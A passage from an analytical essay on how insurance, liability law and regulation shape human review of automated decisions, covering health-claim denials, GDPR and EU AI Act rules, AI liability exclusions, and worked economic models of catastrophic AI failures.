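| Life insurer accepts a bad risk too cheaply | Insurer and its reinsurers | Holdouts, audits, early deaths |
| Life insurer overcharges or declines a good risk | Applicant | Holdouts, if the insurer includes such cases |
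| Health insurer pays for unnecessary care | Insurer, then customers through premiums | Audits of claims |
| Health insurer refuses necessary care | Patient | Appeals and lawsuits |

Suppose a health insurer wrongly denies claims for $10,000 of care each. If 12% of patients appeal and 80% of those win, the insurer pays an average of $960 per claim, plus the cost of handling the appeals. Even if every appeal succeeded, the average would rise only to $1,200. Patients whose denials stand pay for the care themselves or go without it.

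Other pressures reduce the benefit to the insurer. Medicare Advantage plans must spend at least 85% of their revenue on care and quality improvement, and a plan known for refusing claims may lose members. But a plan that spends less on care can also offer lower premiums or extra benefits, which customers notice much sooner than its denial rate.

UnitedHealth says that a coordinator can approve care but only a physician can deny it. Medicare's rules require a physician or another suitable professional to review a denial on medical grounds. The law is a more likely explanation for UnitedHealth's arrangement than claims costs, because an insurer concerned only with costs would have people check its payments and let software handle the denials.

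### Laws that require a person

California tightened its rules with Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025. The law bars a health insurer's software from denying, delaying or changing care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the relevant area may do that, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the treating doctor's recommendation. The software must also use information about the individual patient, not just data about a group.

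The law would in effect forbid a 1.2-second review, but it sets no minimum time, and a regulator would have to check the insurer's logs to see whether anyone had opened the file. Federal law also prevents it from applying to most Medicare Advantage plans and many large employers' plans. Under 2024 federal guidance, a Medicare Advantage insurer can use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay but can't end the stay because of that prediction alone.

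The European Union has a broader rule in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An insurer or lender can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, the law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can insist on human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A mortgage applicant rejected by software would have these rights in the EU. In the United States, the lender has to give the main reasons for a rejection, but federal law doesn't entitle the applicant to a human review.

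Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but European data protection regulators have said that a company can't avoid it just by adding an employee who approves everything. They say the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's highest court made it harder still in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan because of a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have been fully answerable, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan.

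UnitedHealth defends itself much as SCHUFA did, by saying that its software only makes a prediction and that someone else decides. A European court would ask how strongly the physicians and coordinators relied on that prediction. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't say exactly how much reliance is too much, though, so a bank that sometimes departs from the score can argue that it decides for itself.

The EU's AI Act goes into more detail about the reviewer. Its list of high-risk systems includes software that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits and stay aware of automation bias. The Act also requires companies that use the systems to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment this year postponed these duties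 to December 2, 2027. The insurance entry covers underwriting, so a system like PxDx, which only reviews claims, might fall outside it.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher, thinks laws like these can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people mostly can't provide the oversight required of them, for the reasons that appeared in the breast screening and aviation research. He also found that the policies legitimize bad software. An agency can adopt a system it couldn't otherwise defend by promising that a person will check it, and can then blame that person when the system goes wrong.

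Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all before they adopt it. Agencies that rely on human oversight would have to show by experiment that it works and let the public review the evidence. Green wrote about governments, but the argument applies at least as well to a health insurer that profits from the errors its reviewers miss.

PxDx supports Green's view. According to the lawsuit, California law already required an individual review when Cigna issued its denials, but patients got only a doctor's signature. A rule that requires only a doctor's involvement can be met for about 5 cents a claim.

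Defenders of human review reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that people should be able to challenge automated decisions, partly because this respects their dignity and holds institutions accountable. A patient appealing a denial needs a person with the authority to reverse it.

The lawsuits partly support this reply. The patients suing Cigna and UnitedHealth have got this far largely because the insurers had promised that doctors would decide. If the plans had said software would decide, the patients would have had to prove that each denial was medically wrong, which is much harder. The requirement did not prevent doctors' review from being nominal, but it gave patients a way to challenge it.

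But lawsuits are slow and very few patients appeal, so an insurer can keep saving money on unappealed denials while a case is pending. Lokken died before the UnitedHealth suit was filed, and nearly three years after it began, no court had decided whether either company did anything wrong.

Green's demand for evidence is compatible with the right to appeal, and the holdouts that life insurers already run would help with both. A health insurer could take a random sample of the denials its software recommends and send them to independent doctors with enough time to read the files. At 20 minutes each and $150 an hour, 1,000 reviews would cost $50,000. They would measure the share of wrong denials, including those nobody appeals, to within about three percentage points. Life insurers run holdouts because slippage costs them money. Health insurers have much less reason to look for wrongful denials,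 so a regulator would probably have to require the sample and publish the results.

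## Business liability insurance: exclusions for AI and demands for human review

Insurers have automated many of their own decisions, but they are much warier of paying for other companies' automated mistakes. Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard clauses they can add to business policies to exclude losses from generative AI. Brokers also report that underwriters prefer to see a person involved in automated decisions and often offer less cover without one. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that insurance generally pushes people out of automated decisions.

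Insurers are cautious mainly because they have few AI claims to learn from and fear correlated failures. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of an AI that inspects goods on a production line. If it is set up incorrectly, it can pass an entire defective run before anyone notices, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. The insurer Chubb similarly warns in its April customer guide, *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, that AI makes losses more severe and more likely to happen together.

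### What the exclusions remove

Most US insurers base their general liability policies on forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. These policies cover injuries, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and some copyright claims over advertisements.

ISO now offers insurers three optional AI exclusions, which Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes.

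| Form | Losses from generative AI that it removes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in cover for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create "content or responses" (ISO's *Exclusion*, 2025). That plainly includes chatbots, but whether it includes a model that only scores loan applications or mammograms depends on how a court interprets "response."

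A loss only has to "arise out of" the AI to be excluded. Rosanes points out in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a contractor who used AI for a single estimate on an otherwise conventional job could have a later claim excluded.

CG 40 48 and CG 35 08 have no exception for output that a person has checked, so human review doesn't restore the cover. If an engineer approves an AI-assisted drawing and the building fails, the insurer may still be able to refuse the claim. The broker Gallagher raises this risk in *What construction companies should know*.

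These exclusions therefore give a firm no new reason to keep a reviewer. Without insurance for AI errors, the hypothetical firm from the first section would have to pay all claims over those errors itself, even in an unusually bad year. That might persuade it to use less AI, but keeping a reviewer who adds errors wouldn't reduce the claims.

Many automated decisions, such as refusing a loan, cause financial loss rather than injury, which general liability policies don't usually cover. Companies instead buy errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes, and directors and officers insurance, which covers lawsuits against managers. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for these policies. According to Insurance Journal, it excludes claims over the use or development of AI, including a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's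 material came from AI. It also excludes claims about the policyholder's own policies and procedures for AI, so a company sued for supervising its AI badly could have no cover.

### How many insurers use them

Nobody seems to know how many policies contain these clauses. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, couldn't tell Insurance Journal in July how many insurers had adopted them.

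The best available figures are counts of regulatory filings, because insurers usually have to file new wording in each state. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by July 31, up from none in mid-2025, according to Rosanes. Of these, 2,369 were in force. One insurer can account for many records, so about 80 insurers that each filed one exclusion in 49 states and the District of Columbia would produce about 4,000.

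Insurers also file forms they may never use. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the agents' association Big "I", calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool". Seven insurers made more than 60% of the generative AI filings in the first four months of the year. About 40% were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after another policy has reached its limit, so insurers seem to have protected themselves against the largest losses first.

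Regulators have rarely blocked these exclusions. By April they had approved over 41% and rejected less than 1%. In July, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) put the approved share above 80%.

Even so, most policies don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that, in March, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither included nor excluded it. In September, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers were still silent on AI. Some British insurers now state that they cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

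### Policies written for AI

A few specialists sell the AI cover that other insurers are removing. Armilla, which sells policies backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched an AI liability policy in April 2025. It covers legal costs and liabilities when an AI makes critical errors or otherwise fails to perform as intended, according to Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance*. In January 2026, Armilla raised its limit to $25 million per organization and improved its cover for autonomous agents (Armilla, 2026). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) raised $15 million in 2025 to combine insurance with audits and certification for AI agents, Fortune (2025) reported.

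Trout and colleagues report that policy limits across this market reach $50 million, and estimate that the largest companies will want ten to a hundred times as much cover. They describe the policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow. Sellers publish little about prices. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, more than two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for dedicated AI cover.

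Specialist insurers will cover AI agents that act with little human oversight, and they can use tests to decide which ones to insure. An AI agent must pass performance tests every quarter to be certified under AIUC's own standard. Such cover could make it easier to remove people from decisions, as Doctronic's malpractice policy did for its prescription AI in Utah.

### Do insurers require a reviewer?

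Brokers are the main source for the claim that insurers want human review. WTW (2025) writes that some insurers will cover fully autonomous AI, but often with lower limits or strict conditions. It says one reason underwriters like having a person involved is that any mistake is then likely to be human error, which traditional insurance "covers readily". By that logic, a reviewer could make a loss easier to insure without preventing it, much as a driver can be blamed for an error made by a car's software.

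Other reports mostly describe questions that underwriters ask. According to Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here — and Insurers Are Learning to Write the Rules*, underwriters look for a person who can override the model if it begins to drift. *AI Liability Insurance*, by the British broker Get Indemnity, lists a question about how the customer checks what its AI produces.

The broker Jeziorski (2026) says in *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* that insurers are denying claims under clauses that exclude "unvetted" machine-learning decisions. Such a clause would be a real demand for human review, but Jeziorski doesn't name a policy that contains one.

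Chubb's guide is better evidence because it comes from an insurer. Chubb advises customers to ask which controls their underwriter expects and whether these will be warranties, which are promises the customer can lose its cover by breaking. Its examples of controls include calling someone back to confirm a payment and having two people approve it. These human checks are meant to stop fraud, and Chubb doesn't make review of an AI's decisions a condition of cover.

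There is decent evidence that underwriters ask about human review, but little public evidence that they require it or give a discount for it. The answers still matter, because insurers can often refuse a claim or cancel a policy over a materially false answer in the application. If a company says a person reviews every decision but gives that person two seconds for each, its insurer may refuse to pay a large claim.

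Refusing to cover unreviewed AI would probably do much more to keep human reviewers in place than offering a discount for review, unless a competing insurer agreed to cover it. The hypothetical firm saves $500,000 in wages and $75,000 in premium by dropping its reviewer. To outweigh those savings, an insurer would have to add more than $575,000 to the $1 million premium for unreviewed AI, a surcharge of over 57%. By comparison, Trout and colleagues cite discounts of up to 25% for good cybersecurity and premium differences of up to about 40% between nuclear plants.

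### Once insurers have data

Insurers may stop preferring human review once they have better data. In an AIUC analysis presented by Trout and colleagues, AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. AIUC acknowledges that the data are noisy and combine very different harms. But if claims follow the same pattern, insurers that avoid AI will lose customers to insurers that cover it cheaply. Some car insurers already give discounts for automated driving.

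However, the worst incidents seem to be getting more expensive, and old claims may be a poor guide to new systems. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy. They want insurers to rely more on tests of the current system.

Human review is fairly easy to test because a reviewer changes the outcome only by overriding the AI, so an insurer can ignore the decisions on which they agree. The invented firm's reviewer makes 270 overrides a year, of which 120 are right and 150 are wrong. If experts rechecked about 310 overrides, or 14 months' worth, that would typically be enough to show with ordinary statistical confidence that the reviewer was adding errors on balance. An insurer relying on claims would need nearly 40 years to show the same thing. At $50 a recheck, the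 test would cost about $15,500.

Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters ask for override rates, but the rate alone wouldn't be much use. The invented firm's rate is 0.27%, which could mean that the AI is very good or that the reviewer isn't checking its decisions. An insurer that demanded a higher rate would get more wrong overrides.

For this firm, the test would give the insurer a good reason to stop asking for a reviewer. At an agency like Michigan's, where reviewers prevented many false accusations, it would give the insurer a good reason to keep asking for one. But the test counts every error equally, so a reviewer who prevented one disaster in 20 years would look useless (see the next section).

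### Why the insurer has to check

Bauer (2026) argues in *Insuring the Fallback* that an insurer can weaken human review, even while selling more cover, if it never checks the reviewers. The argument is based on a mathematical model of professional firms that use AI, such as radiology groups and auditors.

In the model, the AI fails on some jobs. Skilled firms keep their staff practiced enough to notice and fix most of these failures, while other firms let that ability fade. Clients can't tell from the finished work which firms are skilled, because the AI writes equally well for both kinds. But a skilled firm can signal its skill by pledging to pay damages if an AI failure gets through, because the pledge costs it less than it would cost other firms.

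In Bauer's scenario, the AI fails on 25% of jobs. Skilled firms rescue 84% of the failed jobs and unskilled firms rescue 17%. Clients can prove 60% of the failures that nobody rescues. A $100,000 pledge therefore costs a skilled firm about $2,400 a job in expected damages and an unskilled firm about $12,400. Only the skilled firm will offer the pledge if the extra fee clients will pay for skill makes it worthwhile for that firm but not for the unskilled one. The range of fees that meet this condition is about $10,000 wide.

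If the firm instead pledges $1 million, ten times as much, and insures 90% of it with an insurer that charges every firm the same, the firm still pays only $100,000 of the pledge itself. Only that part costs skilled and unskilled firms different amounts, so the range is still about $10,000 wide. Clients are better protected, but they are no better able to tell from the pledge which firms are skilled.

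Bauer's general formula for the greatest informative capacity, which determines the maximum width of that range, is

W + (1 + λ)qK

W is the firm's own capital behind the pledge, and K is the most the insurer will pay. λ is the insurer's markup on expected claims, and q is the chance that the insurer's audit reveals whether the firm is skilled. With no audit, q = 0 and the formula reduces to W, whatever the value of K. The table uses Bauer's values of W = 1.2 and λ = 0.25, with amounts treated as millions of dollars, and then doubles K.

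| Chance that the audit reveals skill (q) | K = $1.8 million | K = $3.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| 0.45 | $2.2 million | $3.2 million |
| 1 | $3.5 million | $5.7 million |

The bottom row exceeds W and K combined because the markup magnifies the difference between a skilled firm's premium and an unskilled firm's.

Unaudited insurance can also do some harm. If every firm pays the same price, skilled firms overpay to cover the others, so the pledge makes sense for them only on larger jobs. They also have less reason to maintain their staff's skills.

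In the model, an insurer acting alone would never pay for the audit, because it costs money and would stop skilled firms from overpaying. A rival might audit firms to win the skilled ones with lower prices, but the model has only one insurer. Bauer proposes a standard for documenting or disclosing audits, so that the firms that benefit could buy them.

Bauer also identifies a problem that no insurance arrangement can solve. As the AI improves, the staff's skill makes less difference to the result, and a job must be more valuable for the pledge to be worth offering.

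All of this is theory, and Bauer chose the figures for illustration. Nobody has measured how the share of AI errors that people catch depends on how much they practice. Bauer suggests testing the model by comparing firms whose insurers checked human review with firms whose insurers did not, to see how the work each group guaranteed changed after the January exclusions. Bauer has not run this test.

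### Can insurers make AI safer?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can act as private regulators by inspecting their customers, insisting on precautions and charging less for safer conduct. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* applies this idea to AI agents. Its contributors include people at insurers, universities and AI companies, but the lead author works for AIUC, which would gain from a larger market.

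Trout and colleagues argue that insurers need a shared database of incidents and near misses, consistent policy wording, and standards that an auditor can check. They also want insurers to keep testing customers' systems after selling the policy, and to investigate what went wrong after each major loss. They propose a pricing formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

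Severity is the cost of an incident, which insurers could partly estimate by trying to make the AI fail as badly as possible. They would estimate the probability from tests under normal conditions and the exposure from how much the AI is used. The other factors adjust for the system's safeguards, the industry and the risk that many customers have losses at once.

For the invented firm without its reviewer, the first three terms multiply to $800,000 ($20,000 × 0.04% × 100,000 decisions). Trout and colleagues expect good human oversight to lower the system factor. But this firm's reviewer increases claims by 7.5%, so an insurer that applied the formula accurately would charge the firm more with the reviewer than without.

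The best precedent they offer is anesthesia. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and US anesthesiologists pooled their claims records to find out what was injuring patients. Insurers then cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the resulting practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Monitoring equipment also improved a great deal in those years, so insurers weren't responsible for the whole decline. They also had an unusually strong incentive to prevent injuries under anesthesia, which are often severe and lead to expensive claims. They would have much less reason to prevent errors that rarely lead to such claims.

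Other researchers are more skeptical. For *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people who buy and sell directors and officers insurance, and found that insurers did very little to monitor how their customers ran their companies. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that enthusiasts exaggerate how much insurers reduce risk.

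Trout and colleagues accept part of this criticism. An insurer that pays for safety research or a common standard also helps its competitors, so each would rather keep its data to itself. Insurers also tend to ask fewer questions when they are competing hard for customers. Underwriters may be too trusting. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

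Trout and colleagues want reinsurers, who share the losses, to require minimum checks from every insurer they cover. An insurer that tested its customers' human reviewers would then be less likely to lose business to one that accepted customers' claims about their reviewers without testing them.

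## Rare catastrophic failures: why premiums undercount them

The invented firm from the first section saves money by dropping its reviewer, who costs $500,000 a year and adds $60,000 in claims. But those figures leave out disasters. Suppose the AI also has a 1-in-200 chance each year of a failure that causes $500 million of harm to other people, and that the reviewer would stop half of these failures.

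Disasters then cause an average of $2.5 million of harm a year without a reviewer and $1.25 million with one. Review costs $560,000 and prevents $1.25 million of expected harm, so it is worth having, and under Hand's formula, the firm would be negligent if it dropped it. Yet the firm and its insurer would still save money by dropping review.

### Who gains from the reviewer

Suppose a firm has $40 million in assets and a liability policy that pays at most $10 million. If a disaster causes $500 million in losses, the insurer pays $10 million, the firm loses all its assets, and the victims never recover the other $450 million.

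| | Share of a $500 million loss | Expected yearly gain from review |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $10 million | $25,000 |
| Firm | $40 million | $100,000 |
| Victims | $450 million | $1,125,000 |

The firm and the insurer together gain $125,000 a year from a review that costs them $560,000. Even excluding wages, the insurer loses money on the reviewer, because it saves $25,000 on disasters but pays $60,000 more in ordinary claims. So even an insurer that knew the exact chance of a disaster would charge this firm about $44,000 more with the reviewer than without.

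The review would pay for itself only if the firm and its insurer together stood to lose at least $224 million, which is more than 20 times the firm's policy limit.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call someone "judgment proof" if they can't pay what a court orders them to. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explained why such people take up risky activities too readily and spend too little on making them safe. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, since they lose $30,000 either way. One of Shavell's examples is an electric company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage.

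The problem especially affects safeguards that limit the damage from a disaster. Suppose the hypothetical firm could install a cutoff that reduced the damage from $500 million to $50 million. The cutoff would save the victims $450 million, but the firm and its insurer would lose $50 million with or without it, so they would have no financial reason to pay for it.

Shavell found that negligence law reduces the problem, because someone who takes proper care owes nothing. Without a reviewer, the firm and its insurer expect to pay $250,000 a year for disasters. If courts accepted having a reviewer as reasonable care, it would save them the whole amount instead of half. The review would then pay for itself once they had $112 million at stake, half as much as before. But if the firm had no reviewer, victims might be unable to prove that one would probably have stopped the failure, as with unreviewed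 medical diagnoses, because the reviewer in this example stops only half of failures.

The firm also has little reason to buy a bigger policy. If it insured the full $500 million, 92% of the premium would cover harm it could never have paid for itself. A firm that cares only about its own money would rather keep the low limit and go bankrupt after a catastrophic failure.

### Ten years without a disaster

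We have so far assumed that the insurer knows the true risk, but a real insurer would have to estimate it. The formula from the Utah prescription reviews also gives the chance of going a given number of years without a disaster.

| Yearly chance of disaster | No disaster in 10 years | No disaster in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 (no reviewer) | 95% | 61% |
| 1 in 400 (with reviewer) | 98% | 78% |
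| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% |

An insurer would expect ten years without a catastrophic failure in every row, so such a record is almost no help in determining which row is right. With 95% confidence, it rules out only a yearly chance above about one in four. Showing from claims that the reviewer halves the risk would take about 4,600 years of records from each of two otherwise identical firms. The same test needed nearly 40 years of records to detect the reviewer's effect on ordinary claims.

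This uncertainty matters because the reviewer is worth $560,000 only if the yearly chance of disaster is above about 1 in 450. Dropping the reviewer is a serious mistake if the chance is 1 in 200 but the right decision if it is 1 in 1,000. Sensible people could disagree about which rate is correct for their whole careers, because the same clean record could fit either one.

Rechecking a sample of the reviewer's overrides doesn't solve the problem either. This reviewer makes 270 overrides a year and stops a disaster once in 400 years, or once in every 108,000 overrides.

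Insurers do cover other rare disasters, such as hurricanes, but they set those premiums by simulating thousands of storms using more than a century of weather records, rather than from one town's claims. AI has no comparable record, and if a firm updates its model every three months, ten years without a disaster would span 40 versions. Testers can try to make the current version fail as badly as possible, which may show that a disaster could happen but not how often it would.

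An insurer in this position might also guess too high. Aircraft insurers charge more for jets flown by one pilot, though the evidence for doing so is fairly mixed, and many business insurers have excluded AI from their coverage. A high guess could protect the reviewer's role, but only if the insurer believed that the reviewer lowered the risk.

### A hundred firms, one model

Insurers usually estimate the risk of rare events by pooling records from many customers. A hundred firms over ten years provide 1,000 firm-years of data. If each firm had an independent 1-in-200 risk of disaster each year, the chance that none of them had one in that time would be 0.7%, so ten years without a disaster would be good evidence that the risk was lower.

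But if all the firms use the same model and the danger is a flaw in it, the flaw causes disasters at all 100 firms or at none, so the chance of a decade without a disaster goes back up to 95%. Weil and colleagues warn about this kind of correlated failure, in which one faulty model harms many applications because only a few companies develop the most capable systems.

Most cases fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between disasters at any two firms, *n* firms provide about as much evidence on the average risk as this number of independent firms:

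*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

With 100 firms and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the records provide about as much information as those of nine independent firms. With a correlation of 0.5, the number falls to about two. The records are still useful for finding faults that arise separately at each firm, such as bad data or careless staff, but they are much weaker evidence about the model that all the firms share.

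Correlation also changes what the insurer has to charge. Suppose it sells each of the 100 firms a $10 million policy. Its average payout for disasters is $5 million a year, or $50,000 a firm, whether or not the failures are correlated. If they are independent, $30 million would cover its payouts in all but about one year in 600. If they all come from one flaw, it needs $1 billion to be sure of paying. If holding money in reserve costs 6% a year, the insurer must spend $18,000 a year per firm when failures are independent and $600,000 when they share a flaw.

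Few customers would pay $600,000 on top of a premium of about $1 million, so the insurer would probably lower the limit or exclude the risk. Even if better reviewers halved the chance of the disaster, it would still cost the insurer $1 billion, so an insurer that insisted on being able to pay would have to hold just as much capital. It could therefore charge a lot for the risk and still give hardly any discount for reducing it.

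### Measuring the worst years

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, propose that firms and insurers judge an AI by its losses in bad years, measured by conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases. They use the worst 5%.

For the invented firm, the worst 5% of years are ten in every 200. One of those ten contains the $500 million disaster, so disasters contribute $50 million to the CVaR but only $2.5 million to the average loss across all years. The reviewer cuts the $50 million to $25 million. These figures count the whole loss, including the part the firm couldn't pay.

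Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki apply the measure to an AI that scores mammograms and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. They simulate 1,000 scenarios with different claim costs for two services. One screens 50,000 women a year, of whom 0.8% have cancer, and the other does 6,000 diagnostic examinations, of which 15% find cancer. Some scenarios raise the cost of all claims in a period together, as a wave of lawsuits or a faulty version of the software might.

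They then compared the threshold that minimizes the CVaR with the one that makes the AI most accurate.

| | Screening | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate threshold: scans flagged | 0.01% | 12% |
| Most accurate threshold: cancers found | 1% | 61% |
| Lowest-CVaR threshold: scans flagged | 16% | 71% |
| Lowest-CVaR threshold: cancers found | 67% | 98% |
| Extra CVaR from maximizing accuracy | 77% | 297% |

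Accuracy is a poor target for screening because an AI that flagged nobody would be correct for 99.2% of women. The 77% figure therefore compares the lowest-CVaR threshold with a program that nobody would run. Real US screening recalls 11.6% of women and finds 87% of cancers. The 297% figure is somewhat more useful as a warning, since a hospital that checked only overall accuracy might find an AI that caught 61% of cancers acceptable.

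A screening threshold chosen to minimize the program's own average financial loss finds just 16% of cancers, because Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki assume that every false alarm costs $1,191 in follow-up care but only 2% of missed cancers lead to a paid claim. Focusing on the worst scenarios partly corrects this, because a missed cancer then costs 82 times as much as a false alarm, compared with ten times on average.

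One proposal is for insurers to make the low-risk threshold a condition of cover. The threshold is fairly easy to check, and much easier than a reviewer's attention, because it is a single setting that the software can log with every decision.

### How much review a lower premium buys

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki also ask how much human review a firm should buy if its only reward is a lower premium. Let *r* be the share of scans that a radiologist reviews and *h* the share of the CVaR that reviewing every scan would remove. Using the values they chose for the mammography case,

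CVaR with review = CVaR without review × (1 − *h* × *r*^1.5)

They assume that the premium falls in the same proportion and that reviewing a share *r* of the scans costs *C* × *r*³, where *C* is the cost of reviewing all of them. The first reviews are cheap because the radiologist can concentrate on the scans the AI is least sure about.

The firm should add reviews until one more costs as much as it saves. If *A* is the premium without review, that happens when

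1.5 × *A* × *h* × *r*^0.5 = 3 × *C* × *r*²

so the best share is

*r* = (*A* × *h* ÷ 2*C*)^(2/3)

or 100% if the formula gives more than that. With *h* set at 0.5, the firm should review 33% of screening scans and 46% of diagnostic ones. Full review of the screening scans would cost $1.75 million a year, which is more than the entire premium of about $1.3 million.

The formula implies that the firm will buy less review as the AI improves, for two reasons. A better AI has a lower premium, so the firm has less to save. It also has a lower *h*, because Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki define *h* as the AI's tail loss relative to a human's. If a new version halves the AI's tail loss and both *A* and *h* halve with it, *r* drops by about 60%.

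Premiums cover only part of what the firm stands to lose, because the policy has limits and excludes the follow-up care. The firm also has to hold capital against bad years. Including the uncovered losses and this capital makes the potential savings 12 times as large in screening and 33 times as large in diagnosis.

| Share of scans worth reviewing | Screening | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| To save premium only | 33% | 46% |
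| To save premium only, after AI's tail loss halves | 13% | 18% |
| Counting retained losses and capital | 100% | 100% |
| Counting them, after AI's tail loss halves | about 70% | 100% |

The second and fourth rows extend the formula by assuming that all the potential savings halve too. Review still falls eventually, but only after the AI gets much better. A firm that leaves the decision to whoever negotiates its insurance could cut review far too early.

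A real hospital shouldn't rely on these percentages, though. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki chose the shapes of the curves and the value of *h* themselves, and they assume that reviewers catch errors and never add any. That assumption fails for the invented firm's reviewer and for the breast screening reviewers in London, who prevented about 25 needless recalls for every cancer they wrongly dismissed.

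On Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki's cost figures, that trade saves money in an average scenario, where a missed cancer costs as much as ten false alarms. In the worst scenarios, a missed cancer costs as much as 82 false alarms, and the same trade would lose money. Human review could therefore reduce a hospital's average loss while making its worst years worse. The comparison is rough because it applies American costs to British readers, but an insurer that wants reviewers to protect it against bad years would need to know which errors they add.

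### When a reviewer can't stop the disaster

The case for the invented firm's reviewer depends heavily on the assumption that the reviewer stops half of all disasters. If the reviewer stopped fewer than about 22%, the review would cost more than the harm it prevented. Reviewers could also cause disasters, as pilots have by crashing planes that their autopilots had been flying safely. Even if the reviewer stopped half of all disasters, the review would not be worth its cost if it caused a new one of the same size more often than about once every 725 years.

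Some failures, such as Knight Capital's, happen so fast that a person can help only by setting limits beforehand or stopping the system early.

Other failures, like the flaw in Price's pneumonia detector, are too subtle to notice one case at a time. To find them, someone has to compare the system's results with what eventually happened to the people involved.

A failure can also be too widespread for case-by-case correction. Suppose a bad update causes 10,000 wrong decisions and the reviewer catches 30% of them. If the reviewer can only override individual decisions, 7,000 people are still harmed. If the same reviewer can stop the whole system after catching three similar errors, the system will typically have made only about ten wrong decisions by then.

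Reviewers also get almost no practice at stopping disasters, and any skill they had may fade while they rely on the AI. A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch failures by planting fake ones among the real decisions. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. If a firm planted 100 failures and its reviewer caught 50, it would know the true catch rate to within about ten percentage points. As long as the planted failures resemble real ones, the firm would learn far more this way than any insurer could from claims.

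### Making firms pay more

Larger compensation awards wouldn't solve the judgment-proof problem. If a court ordered the invented firm to pay $5 billion instead of $500 million, it would still pay only $40 million. Weil and colleagues think AI catastrophes could lead to claims of hundreds of billions of dollars, more than many much larger companies could pay.

One proposal is to expand punitive damages to deal with uninsurable catastrophic risks. Its proponents expect that insurers may have to cover liability for near misses. The idea makes sense if small accidents have the same causes as large ones, because a court can then make a firm pay for the risk of a catastrophe while the firm still has money.

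For example, the invented firm without a reviewer causes $2.25 million a year in expected harm that neither it nor its insurer would ever pay for. Suppose the same weakness also causes a $1 million accident once every 20 years. To make the firm pay for the uncovered harm, a court would have to add $45 million in punitive damages for each accident. This is more than the firm's assets, so it still wouldn't bear the full cost. If the accidents happened every five years, the court would need to add only $11.25 million each time, which the firm could pay.

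The proposal therefore works best for dangers that give frequent warnings. It also requires courts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, which insurers can't do either. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will be constitutional. Even the smaller award in this example is more than 11 times the compensation.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear example

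Weil and colleagues also suggest requiring insurance for some uses of AI. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, explains when such a requirement helps. Suppose a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, they expect to pay $1,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, they pay a premium of $5,000, which is much closer to the $10,000 of harm they can expect to cause.

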